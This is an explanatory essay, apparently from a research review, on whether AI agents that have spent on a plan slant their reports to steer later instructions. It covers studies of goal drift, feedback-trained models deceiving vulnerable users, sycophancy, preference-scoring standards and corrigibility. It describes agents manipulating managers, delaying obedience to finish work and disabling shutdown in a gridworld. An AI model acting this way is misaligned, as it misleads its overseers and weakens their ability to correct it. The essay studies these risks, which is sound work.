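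In one version, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 32 rounds, its goal then changed to profit as planned, and a newer model took over ten rounds later. Most of the newer models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected all its holdings within ten rounds. Vague instructions may explain some such failures. In a related test, GPT-5-mini did much better once its prompt stated that it also had to reinvest the money held in its existing shares.

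In those tests, the instructions announced the change of goal in advance. Menon and colleagues came closest to testing a new order. They let a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then edited its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the conversation, to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Sonnet usually switched if it reasoned at length before acting.

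This is weak evidence that a model would defy a manager. The researchers made the edit silently, and the later messages still pushed towards profit, so the models that carried on may have missed the change. In another test, a user's message contradicted the system prompt before any trading had begun, and the standard Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. A manager who writes "switch to B" also sends an ordinary message, but nobody in these experiments sent one halfway through the work.

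*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents also drift. Agents building software under a standing constraint broke it more readily in one direction than in the other. The paper links the drift to the values at stake, pressure from the agents' surroundings and accumulated context, which a half-finished project has a lot of.

A model can persist with a choice even without an earlier instruction. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose which of six potions to learn to brew in a text game. People who played the game gradually explored, but most of the models either settled on one recipe that worked or learned surprisingly little. A model that keeps moving records to A may likewise be repeating a step that worked before.

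### Winning the user's approval

Training a model to win users' approval can teach it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by trial and error to earn positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

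That makes the behaviour easy to miss. A tester who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable ones (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A company checking its migration agent might likewise read a dozen fair reports and miss the slanted one sent to the most easily persuaded manager. The experiment is two years old and its users were simulated, so it shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often current products manipulate anyone. It also doesn't show that a model would manipulate more after putting more work into a plan.

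Models can also win approval by agreeing with what a user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had a user name a wrong answer, say they were unsure and ask the agent to check. Six of the nine models they could compare then gave fewer correct answers than when the user offered no opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, largely because its searches turned up less evidence for the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened that evidence about as often as they did without the user's opinion but still made more mistakes. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

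Besides agreement with the user, the search tool could also have contributed. It matched words, so an agent that searched for the wrong name got more documents about the wrong person. Whatever the cause, a manager who writes "I think A is still right, can you check?" could get a one-sided answer. Asking for a more thorough check may not help. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading answer, GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, but MiniMax M2.5 opened more of that evidence and became 10.5 points less accurate.

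Sycophancy can produce a ratification without steering, because the agent follows the managers' opinion instead of changing it. If the managers preferred B, a sycophantic agent would favour B in its reports, while a steering agent would still favour A.

There is a little evidence on whether agents admit to drifting from their assigned goal. Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of each run what goal they were pursuing. The agents that had drifted furthest were the most likely to name the competing goal or something close to it, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. These agents did not conceal the drift when asked. A progress report is a harder test of honesty because the agent decides what to mention.

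None of the studies described here tests the whole sequence, in which an agent spends on a plan, then slants its report, and the report changes the principal's instructions. Barkett and colleagues measured where the money went, and Xiao and Yu measured searches and answers. Williams and Carroll studied influence on users, but they varied how vulnerable the users were, not how much work the model had already done.

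### An experiment that would test the whole chain

The records case would make a suitable experiment. An agent would work on A in a simulated office, and then supplier B would appear. The agent would write a report, and a manager would read it and give the next instruction. The researchers would vary how much the agent had already spent and keep everything that matters to the company the same.

Spending on A normally makes A cheaper to finish, which is a good reason for the company to prefer it and for an honest agent to say so. The researchers could remove this reason by fixing the fee and the delivery date, so that from the review onwards the company would pay the same for A as for B and receive either on the same day. The agent would instead lose points from its score for the remaining work. As before, a system that the company wants adds 100 to that score and one it does not want adds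 30.

Four versions would separate past spending from the agent's stake in what happens next:

| Situation at the review | Already spent by the agent | Work left on A | Work left on B | Agent's stake in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has started | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A fault has destroyed the agent's work | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A contractor has left usable programs for A | 0 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| The agent has nearly finished A | 50 | 10 | 60 | 50 |

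If reports favour A more after the fault than when nobody has started work, the agent is attached to what it has spent, because nothing else differs between the two versions. If they favour A more when a contractor has left programs behind, the agent is responding to what it stands to gain. A company would normally face the last version, which could combine both effects.

To measure slant, the researchers could give every agent the same twenty facts, ten in favour of each system, after asking independent readers to confirm that the two sets carry equal weight. If a report mentions a of the facts for A and b of those for B, then

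slant = (a − b)/10

A report with eight facts for A and three for B would score 0.5, and a balanced one would score 0. Readers could also rate each report's tone without knowing which version it came from. Swapping the two suppliers' names between runs would cancel out any bias a model has toward one of the names.

Each manager would then read one report and choose a system, without learning how much anyone had spent. Otherwise the managers' dislike of waste could lead them to choose A even if the report was fair. Another group would read a plain table of all twenty facts, and their choices would estimate what managers prefer on average when no agent steers them. Suppose 40% of the people who read the table chose B, as did 40% of those who read reports from agents with no stake, but only 25% of those who read reports from agents with a stake of 50. The stake would then have reduced B's share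 by 15 percentage points.

Even that would not quite establish steering, since the agent might sincerely have overrated A. To test this, the researchers could tell the agent in half of the runs that its report would go into an archive after the managers had decided. If the slant disappeared from the archived reports, the agent would have been using it to influence the decision. If the slant remained, it would look more like the inflated judgments that Khullar and colleagues found. The researchers could also have some managers mention beforehand that they lean towards B, to see whether the agent simply agrees with them.

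The agent should do the work itself instead of reading a record of it, because Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged what they had just produced. The project would also have to last long enough for a review. Xiao and Yu tried to steer agents into a dead end through the agents' own searches, but many runs ended before the agent had a real chance to change direction. The project should also not resemble a textbook experiment, because naming the conformity test greatly changed the behaviour of Bose's model.

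Language models could cheaply play the managers in early trials, but they may react to things that people would ignore. In nine of the ten models that Xiao and Yu tested, putting a document that supported a wrong answer at the top of the search results made the agent between 7.6 and 66 percentage points more likely to adopt that answer. A model playing a manager could be swayed by the order of a report alone, so the final measurement needs human participants.

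The number of managers needed depends on how persuasive the reports are. If the reports cut the share choosing B from 40% to 10%, as in the worked example, about 30 managers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If they cut the share only to 30%, the experiment would need about 350 per version. Each manager should read a different report, because hundreds of reactions to one unusually persuasive report would be weak evidence about the agent.

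The choice of agent also matters. A model that only reads in its prompt how its work will be scored may ignore the score, so a fair report from it would be weak evidence that an agent trained with rewards for finished projects would also report fairly. The researchers would need to test both kinds. They could train the second on managers' approval, as Williams and Carroll trained theirs on users' feedback.

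## What does an agent do after committing if it is judged by past, present or future preferences?

So far in the worked example, the designers have scored the migration agent by what the company wants at the end of the project. They could instead score it by what the company wanted at the start, what it wants today, or what it would have come to want without steering. Their choice determines whether the agent gains by steering. But under any of these standards, spending 50 on A makes A 50 points more attractive to the agent.

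### A model in which preferences can change

The paper by Carroll and colleagues with the Alice example also offers a general way to compare such standards. The usual model of a learning agent has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

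At each step t, the person has a cognitive state θ_t, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the agent's actions, such as beliefs and moods. An action can change both the outside world and θ_t. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it turns state s into state s′. The same step can therefore have several scores. A company that wants A would score a week's work differently from a company that wants B, even long after that week. Somebody has to choose which cognitive state to use for scoring each step before the agent can maximise anything.

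The earlier definition of an influence incentive, which compares the best-scoring policies with a policy of never acting, is broader than the definition of steering because it also covers side effects. Suppose designers reward an agent only for acting as randomly as possible, and its random actions happen to change what people want. Under this definition, the agent has an influence incentive even though it gains nothing from the change.

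In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob gives 10 points to each step of being left alone and −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original view. No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, so telling the system to do what Bob wants doesn't fully specify what it should do.

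The other main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it −10 per step. An assistant that serves Derek's initial preference pushes him into poetry, which ends that preference. So even an agent with a fixed target can change someone's mind in the course of hitting that target.

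### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for scoring an agent. The table shows what the best policy does to Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and to Derek, when there are at least three steps.

| Standard | Preference that scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one he holds at that step | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
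| Final | The one he holds at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Encourages him until the last step, then stops |
| Initial | The one he held at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | An average of those he might have held by then if the agent had never acted | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time | The one he holds at that step, but the agent may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
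| Myopic | The one he holds at that step, with later steps ignored | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one he could come to hold, and none may rate the policy below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Under the final standard, the agent does something close to ratification with Derek. It keeps him writing poetry for as long as it can, then lets him stop, so that he longs to be a poet again by the time he judges. He then approves of all the steps he spent writing, even though he hated them at the time.

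Carroll and colleagues match most of the standards, at least roughly, to methods that others already use or have proposed. The exceptions are the constrained real-time standard and ParetoUD, which are their own. Recommenders trained on long-run clicks come closest to the real-time standard. The usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, comes closer to the final standard, because the raters judge after reading text that may have flattered or misled them. A developer who first learns what people want and then trains an agent for a long time on that record uses something like the initial standard.

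The initial standard protects Bob only because he started out sceptical. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would keep him one, and would make him one again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every year wouldn't necessarily help, since each time he would say he wanted more conspiracy theories.

The real-time standard can go against what a person prefers both before and after being influenced. In another of the paper's examples, a man gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, he gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced, so he would rather be left alone in either state. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The agent influences him because his influenced self gives higher scores to both options.

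Adding up scores in this way assumes that points from different selves are comparable. If Bob could make his −100 more negative because the system is going to show him conspiracy theories for years, the converted Bob could make his own scores larger in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. The records case relies on the same assumption, because 100 to a company that wants A counts the same as 100 to a company that wants B.

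Carroll and colleagues argue that even careful designers can't study such examples and find a standard that always gives the right answer. They give an example whose numbers are identical to Bob's. Diana is tired, scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after a nudge she has energy and welcomes more nudges. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, yet any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. The difference lies in what we think of exercise and conspiracy theories, or of how each change came about.

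### The records case under each standard

Suppose the company began by wanting A, and its later instruction will decide which system it gets. As before, a system is worth 100 to a company that wants it and 30 to one that doesn't, and either system costs 60 to build. If the agent doesn't try to influence the company, there is a 0.4 chance that the company will come to want B. The table shows how much more the agent scores if the company gets A than if it gets B.

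| Preference used to score the agent | Advantage of A before any spending | Advantage of A after 50 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preference, which was for A | 70 | 120 |
| Final preference, which matches the system the company gets | 0 | 50 |
| Average of the unsteered preferences, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B | 14 | 64 |
| Unsteered preference in this particular case, when that is B | −70 | −20 |

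A scores 100 − 60 = 40 by the initial preference and B scores 30 − 60 = −30, a difference of 70. Each scores 40 by the final preference. A is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72 by the average and B is worth 58, a difference of 14. If the company would have come to want B in this case, A scores −30 and B scores 40.

A formula covers all the rows except the final preference. Let m be the weight on a preference for A, 1 − m the weight on a preference for B, and s the amount already spent on A. Then A is worth 30 + 70m, B is worth 100 − 70m, and

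advantage of A = 140m − 70 + s

The choice between past, present and future preferences determines m, and the commitment adds s whatever m is. Preferences determine how much a finished system is worth, but not how much work remains to finish it. Changing which preferences count can therefore outweigh the effect of earlier spending, but cannot remove it.

If slanted reports cut the chance of a switch from 0.4 to 0.1, steering raises the agent's expected score by 0.3 × 120 = 36 when it is judged by the initial preference, 15 by the final one and 0.3 × 64 = 19.2 by the average. The agent has no reason to steer only if it is judged by the preference the company would have had in that particular case without steering. Slanted reports change the decision only when the company would otherwise have wanted B, so under this scoring the agent loses 20 each time they change it, or 6 on average.

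The last two rows of the table look alike but lead to opposite behaviour. If the agent is judged by the average, A is worth 72 to every company, even one that would have come to want B, so the agent gains nothing by finding out which kind of company it works for. This is a weakness of the natural-shifts standard. If the agent is judged by the preference in the particular case, it does best to let the company decide and then build what it asks for, which scores 70 on average, as before. The agent doesn't need to know in advance what the company will want. Counterfactual learning, the envelope method described earlier, is meant to meet this standard.

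Even under this standard, the result depends on the numbers. In the earlier variation where an unwanted system is worth 60, a company that wants B is still 10 better off finishing A. The agent would then gain 10 by talking the company out of B, and the company would benefit too.

An agent scored by today's preference checks each day what the company wants and plans as if that will not change. While the company wants A, the advantage of A is 120, the same as under the initial preference, so an agent that can foresee an order to switch has a strong reason to prevent the change of mind. Once the company wants B, the advantage of A is −20 and the agent switches willingly.

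The cautious standards have a different problem, which is that they can permit finishing a project they would not have permitted the agent to start. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") requires the agent's policy to score at least as high as doing nothing under every possible preference. Suppose that keeping the old database scores 0. At the start, the agent may not simply build either A or B, because each scores −30 if the company wanted the other. After the agent has spent 50 on A, finishing A passes because it scores 90 under one preference and 20 under the other. Switching to B fails because it still scores −30 under the preference for A. ParetoUD is designed to prevent harm, but it would let an agent that somehow got the first 50 spent go on to finish A.

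The constrained real-time standard would forbid slanted reports. But it would also forbid work on A if managers grow attached to A merely because it is half built. Kanwal and Tran conclude that ParetoUD-style robustness becomes trivial unless one also specifies how to evaluate a change in preferences.

### What counts as leaving the company alone

Scoring an agent by unsteered preferences requires a baseline that describes what the agent would have done instead of steering. Carroll and colleagues use the policy of never acting as their baseline, but admit that it is hard to define in practice. In one of their examples, a recommender must show either news or clickbait, so they count showing news as doing nothing and call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

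For an agent with a commitment, it also matters when the inaction begins. The company might want something different if the agent fell silent today than if nobody had ever started on A, because it now has a half-built system and managers who chose it and would hate to waste the money.

Suppose the company would have had a 0.6 chance of wanting B if nobody had started on A, and the work alone has lowered this to 0.4. With a baseline that starts today, the 0.4 counts as the company's own opinion, so the agent is not penalized for the 0.2 drop the work caused. An agent that expects such a baseline has a reason to do as much of A as possible before the baseline takes effect.

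Starting the baseline before the project avoids this but creates a new reason to steer. Suppose a company would have wanted B if nobody had begun the project, but now wants A and would continue to want it if left alone. An agent scored by what the company would have wanted without the project gains 20 if the company switches to B, so it has a reason to talk the managers out of a preference they sincerely hold and did not get from any report. This would look much like steering to the managers, though some might call it undoing the agent's earlier influence.

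Silence is not a neutral baseline either. If the managers would hear of B only from the agent, a company with a silent agent would keep wanting A because it knew of no alternative. Under the standard, m would be 1, the advantage of A would be 120, and the agent would gain by hiding B's offer. The plain tables of costs and progress suggested earlier are a better baseline because they would include B. They still don't remove any attachment the work has created, and somebody has to decide whether that attachment is the company's own.

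### How far ahead the agent looks

Some researchers have hoped to remove an agent's incentive to influence people by shortening its horizon, which is how far ahead it counts consequences. Others have found that influence can benefit an agent even one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It lets the agent learn kinds of influence that take many steps, and it gives the benefits of influence time to make up for any initial loss. But the agent may also take into account damage that influence does later.

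Bob's case shows how the later gains from influencing someone can outweigh an initial loss. Over H steps, leaving him alone scores 10H by the real-time standard, while showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 + 100(H − 1). The system therefore leaves him alone over two steps, where the scores are 20 and 0, but converts him by showing him conspiracy theories over three, where they are 30 and 100.

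The paper's theorem generalises this to a limited class of cases, in which the person has two possible reward functions, one action permanently switches the person from the first to the second, and nothing happens by chance. Let r₀ be the best long-run average reward per step, by the real-time standard, that an agent can sustain without influencing the person, and let r₁ be such an average that it can sustain after the switch. If r₁ > r₀, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies influence the person. Causing the switch takes a fixed number of steps and loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain from r₁ over r₀ grows with every further step and eventually exceeds that loss.

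Short horizons can still be unsafe despite the theorem. Clickbait gets more engagement right away, but users later stop trusting the recommendations. An agent that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to addict its users.

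Sometimes influence benefits an agent only at intermediate horizons. In another example, an agent gets 1 point a step for doing nothing. If it influences the person, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing if the agent counts between 6 and 15 steps, but not if it counts fewer or more. A designer who found no influence at 5 or 20 steps could not conclude that 10 was safe.

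It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video to increase the length of the viewer's session. It considered only one recommendation at a time, but the length of a session depends on what the viewer and the recommender do next. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system repeatedly retrained on such a measure could come to behave as if it planned ahead.

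Suppose the migration agent has five weeks until the review and receives its score when the managers decide. Each week of slanted reports lowers the chance of a switch by 0.06, so the agent gains 0.06 × 50 = 3 by the final preference but also loses 2.

| Weeks the agent looks ahead | Weeks in which it steers | Gain to the agent | Average loss to a company that would have wanted B |
|---|---|---|---|
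| 5 | 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 0.30 × 20 = 6 |
| 3 | The last 3 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 |
| 1 | The last one | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 |

As before, the loss is averaged over all companies, since only those whose decision changes lose anything. A shorter horizon reduces the harm here because the agent starts steering only once the review falls within that horizon. But an agent that looked only one week ahead would have no reason to start a migration that takes months. Designers could reward each week's work separately, but if the reward depended on whether the managers liked that week's report, the agent could gain by flattering them every week.

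### Weighing past and future selves

One could also combine preferences from different times instead of choosing one moment's. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves whose values may differ. In his view, someone making a decision acts on behalf of the whole collective and should weigh how much each self values each possible course of life.

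*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies this to government influence. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as putting the healthy food at the top of a menu. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged consider themselves better off afterwards. But a nudge can pass this test by changing what people value. For example, a government might nudge someone who would rather stay childless into having a child, and that person might become a devoted parent who is glad of the nudge.

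Asking people both before and after doesn't fully solve the problem. Pettigrew imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he becomes a parent, those values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet it would make him value his life far less. If his present self has three times the weight of his future self, parenthood comes to

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

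and remaining childless to 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. With other numbers, the same weights can favour a change that the person doesn't yet want. If he values parenthood at 8 now but would value it at 128 as a parent, it comes to 38, compared with 12 for staying childless. Pettigrew's proposal is that a nudge is legitimate if such weighted values favour it both before and after it happens.

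The migration agent's steering would pass this test. If the agent steers a company that began by wanting A, both the earlier and the later company want A, and finishing A is worth 100 − 10 = 90. If it doesn't steer, the company comes to want B and switches. With the same weights as before, B is worth ¾ × 30 + ¼ × 100 = 47.5, or −12.5 after costs. Giving the later company the larger weight raises this to 22.5, still far below 90. The company that would have wanted B exists only if the agent doesn't steer, so the calculation leaves out how much that company would value a finished A.

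Pettigrew has a better answer for people who haven't yet made up their minds, like the managers when B appears. He considers whether a government may push people towards an end they have not chosen, and concludes that it may only if they would have chosen that end themselves. Otherwise the government is using its power to shape what its citizens want, much as if it put party propaganda in schools. He extends the objection to any actor with very significant power over a person's life. An agent that writes most of what the managers read about databases has such power on a small scale. By this reasoning, the agent is wrong to steer the managers to A if they would otherwise have come to want B. This test again depends on their unsteered preference, for which it is difficult to choose a baseline.

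Pettigrew thinks we should usually give some weight to the preferences of each of our past, present and future selves, and that we may owe a lot of weight to those of a past self whose sacrifice benefits us. A company that paid for half of A made a sort of sacrifice, but it benefits less from that sacrifice if it later stops wanting A.

Once the agent has spent 50, even a little weight on the company's earlier preference can be enough to favor A. Suppose that the company has come to want B without any steering, and let m be the weight on its earlier preference for A. Before any spending, the advantage of A is 140m − 70, so A is better only if m is more than one half. After the agent has spent 50, the advantage is 140m − 20, so A is better if m is more than one seventh. Two people who disagreed slightly about how much weight the earlier preference deserves might therefore both have chosen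 B at the start but disagree about which option to choose by the review.

### Assistants anchored to old preferences

An agent may also rely on old preferences because it is slow to learn new ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models many people using assistants that learn slowly in this way. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, and each user's values drift towards that estimate because the user relies on the assistant. Meanwhile the world changes, and users also learn from experience which values suit it.

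If the world changes at a steady speed v, users' values end up trailing behind it by a constant distance:

lag = (v/e)(1 + a/r)

Here e is how quickly users learn from experience, r is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and a is how strongly the assistant pulls users towards that estimate. With no pull, the lag is v/e. With the paper's default settings, a and r are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. A pull five times as strong as the default makes the lag six times as large as it is with no pull.

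Users may not notice the pull. However strong it is, the distance between a user's values and the assistant's estimate of them settles at v/r, because the assistant holds the user back as it falls behind. In the model, people stop using an assistant only if it seems out of touch with them, and with the default settings the probability of use is about 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In one simulation of a sudden change in the world, users under a weak pull recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

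Tomašev and colleagues connect this to Pettigrew's theory, since an assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to past selves. But the direction of their main result follows from their assumptions, because the assistant can pull users only towards what they valued earlier, and the model measures success by how well people's values fit the world around them. The model doesn't show how strongly real assistants pull anyone. Its assistants have no projects of their own and nothing to gain from holding a user back.

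A commitment would make slow learning worse. Suppose the migration agent updates its estimate of the company's wishes once a week by the same rule, with r = 0.1, and the company suddenly switches from wanting A to wanting B. After n weeks, the agent still gives A a weight of 0.9ⁿ. If it has spent nothing, it favours A until that weight falls below one half, which takes seven weeks. If it has spent 50, the weight has to fall below one seventh, which takes nineteen. During the extra twelve weeks, the agent could sincerely report that A was the better choice by its estimate of the company's wishes.

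Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the pull whenever users have fallen behind, while also speeding up the assistant's learning. In their simulation, weakening the pull alone was not enough, because the assistant's outdated estimate later pulled users part of the way back. But both adjustments depend on the distance between what users value and what would suit the world as it is now. The migration agent would therefore need to know already whether the company ought to want B, which the managers were going to decide at the review.

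## Why should a new instruction override the one the agent has been carrying out?

An agent that always follows the company's most recent instruction doesn't have to weigh past preferences against present ones. Most people would expect an employee to do the same. But it is surprisingly hard to say why the latest instruction should take priority, and this rule leaves a committed agent free to influence the next instruction.

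The question comes from research on corrigible agents. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding goal is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that earlier researchers had tried to combine corrigibility with a useful goal, such as curing cancer. Harms considers this fragile, because an agent with such a goal has reasons to resist anyone who might stop it. An agent whose only goal is to stay correctable avoids that conflict, but it still has to know which of its principal's commands to follow, which Harms lists among the problems he has not solved.

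Suppose a woman tells her agent on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday tells it to buy oranges instead. The agent should buy oranges. Monday's command has some authority, because the agent should have gone on buying apples if she had said nothing on Tuesday, but Tuesday's command has more.

### What changes between Monday and Tuesday

An agent that obeyed only the woman as she is now would never do anything, because every command takes time to say and hear and so comes from a slightly earlier version of her. The agent could assume that she still wants what she asked for a moment ago, but then it would be acting on its own estimate of her wishes, with her words as one piece of evidence among many. If it thought it knew her wishes better than she did, it might ignore her when she told it to stop. AI researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers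 to people only to learn what they want has no reason to defer once it thinks it knows.

If the principal asks for oranges on Tuesday, the agent still has reason to buy them on Wednesday, so a command doesn't lose its force just because the person who gave it is in the past. We therefore can't explain why Tuesday's instruction overrides Monday's by saying that Monday's principal no longer exists. That explanation would also rest on a disputed claim about time. Some philosophers hold that past, present and future are equally real, and it would be odd if what the agent should buy depended on whether they are right.

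A new instruction doesn't get its authority from the principal knowing more than she did before. She usually does know more on Tuesday than she did on Monday, and may have heard that oranges are on sale. But people also forget things, and a student who has forgotten half her coursework by August can still tell her agent what to do. If knowing more gave a person authority, next week's principal would outrank today's, and the agent could refuse a request today because she would know more later.

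Suppose a principal asks for apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday. On Tuesday she can remember Monday's instruction and her reasons for it, whereas on Monday she could only guess what she would ask for the next day. But the agent should still buy oranges even if she has forgotten why she wanted apples.

The present principal can also respond to what the agent does. The notes she left earlier may not cover every question the agent has, because she couldn't foresee them all, and notes can't settle some questions. For example, if the agent doubts that she wrote a note, it will have the same doubt about a second note confirming the first. Only the present principal can see what the agent is doing now and tell it to stop. This explains why corrections deserve special treatment, but not why an old instruction still counts when nobody is correcting it.

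### Later laws and earlier ones

Similarly, a law against murder does not weaken with age, but a legislature can replace it tomorrow. We could think of the woman's commands the same way, as exercises of an authority she holds the whole time. Each stays in force until she uses that authority to change it.

In law, a later statute repeals an earlier one if the two are inconsistent. The Iowa Code's *Conflicting amendments to same statutes* (2017) requires anyone interpreting two amendments to the same statute to give effect to both if possible. If that is impossible, the later amendment prevails. An agent would also do well to try to follow both instructions before treating the new one as a replacement. For example, a manager who writes "find out what B would cost" has not cancelled the move to A.

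The usual justification for letting a later law override an earlier one is that the later legislature knew about the earlier law and meant to replace it. The same applies to the woman on Tuesday, who needs to remember that she asked for apples but not why. But on Monday she knew she might change her mind, and she gave the command anyway. Monday's command may also have been a correction, since she gave it because the agent wasn't buying apples. If correcting the agent confers authority, both commands have it. The Iowa rule doesn't depend on what the later legislature knew or meant, since it covers amendments that don't refer to each other.

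In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber (1990) considers a different justification for letting the newer statute prevail, that statutes can amend one another and the newer one is more likely to be doing the amending. He objects that this power does not explain why only newer statutes repeal others by implication, or why it is so hard to protect a statute from later ones. Appealing to the legislature's current intent doesn't help, because that only restates the claim that the latest intent should prevail. Newer law also doesn't always prevail, since an old constitution overrides a new statute by ranking higher.

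### Five ways to weigh commands

If none of these answers shows that the present instruction must take priority, an agent might weigh instructions differently and still be corrigible. Here is how five possible rules would handle the fruit example.

| Rule | What the agent buys after Tuesday's command | Can the woman correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: each command overrides earlier ones | Oranges | Yes, at once |
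| Past-favouring: what she said as of some earlier time, such as a week ago, comes first, and newer commands count where they don't conflict with it | Apples for another week, then oranges | Yes, after a wait |
| Delayed: every command takes effect after a fixed time | Apples until the delay is over, then oranges | Yes, after a wait |
| Time-neutral: all commands count equally, whatever their age | Neither has a majority | Only by outvoting her earlier commands |
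| Reverse: each command overrides later ones | Apples | No |

The time-neutral rule gets worse the longer the agent works. Suppose the woman has the agent ask her every day what to buy, and she answers "apples" 364 times. Then the price of apples soars and she says "oranges". She would have to say it another 364 times before oranges had a majority.

The past-favouring and delayed rules seem acceptable if the wait is short. Even a standard agent has a tiny delay, because it takes time to hear and process an instruction. A wait of a billion years would make correction meaningless. Somewhere in between, the agent stops being corrigible, but nobody has found a principled place to draw the line. A past-favouring agent must also let its reference point move forward. If it always prioritised last Monday's instructions, Tuesday's correction would never take effect.

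Corrigibility requires that the principal keep the power to correct the agent, so when two commands contradict each other, the later one must eventually override the earlier one. This does not seem to require that the present have special authority.

An agent can defeat a new instruction without refusing it, by continuing its earlier work before it obeys. Suppose the migration agent has spent 50 on A when the order to switch to B arrives. It obeys two weeks later, after spending the last 10 to finish A. Switching is still right for a company that wants B, but the 10 is wasted. Now suppose an unwanted system is worth 45 instead of 30. At the review, the company would get 40 by switching and 45 − 10 = 35 by finishing A. Two weeks later, it would still get 40 by switching, but A would be finished and worth 45, so the company would do best to withdraw its order.

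### Shaping the order before it comes

An agent that obeys every order at once can still steer its principal's future instructions. The migration agent already does best by switching when told to, so requiring it to obey gives it no less reason to slant its reports.

Some agents gain from steering only because they have to obey. An agent scored by the company's original preference for A gets 90 for finishing A and −30 for switching. If it could ignore orders, it would finish A whatever the managers said, so their opinion wouldn't affect its score. Once it has to obey, its score depends on their opinion, and it gains the 36 points worked out earlier by slanting its reports. The agent in Hudson's grid had the same reason to disable shutdown requests once it could no longer ignore them.

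Other ways of weighing commands mostly change the point at which steering benefits the agent. A time-neutral agent, which weighs all commands equally, would gain by asking the managers every week whether to carry on, because ten casual approvals would outweigh a single order to switch. A reverse agent would concentrate on the first briefing, since nothing the managers said afterwards could undo it.

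It is also unclear how an agent should treat an order that it expects but has not received. If it can ignore expected orders, it can foresee a switch away from A and hurry to finish A first without disobeying any instruction. If expected orders carry the same weight as real ones, it can abandon A based on its own forecast, which also takes the decision away from the managers. Telling the managers about the forecast and asking what to do would avoid both problems, but a rule about which command takes priority doesn't require the agent to do this.

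### Empowering the principal

Harms's idea of empowerment is meant to rule out steering as well as disobedience. In one of his stories, an agent called Cora works for Prince, a man who gets drunk on Friday nights. She could drug him to change this, and she expects that he would later approve of the change. Instead she raises the matter with him, although she expects him to refuse, and he does. His later approval would be a sincere ratification, but a corrigible agent does not treat it as permission.

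Harms also tried to express empowerment mathematically. Roughly, people have power over an outcome if it suits them better when their orders come from their own values than when the orders come from somebody else's:

power = E[v(d) | orders based on v] − E[v(d) | orders based on v′]

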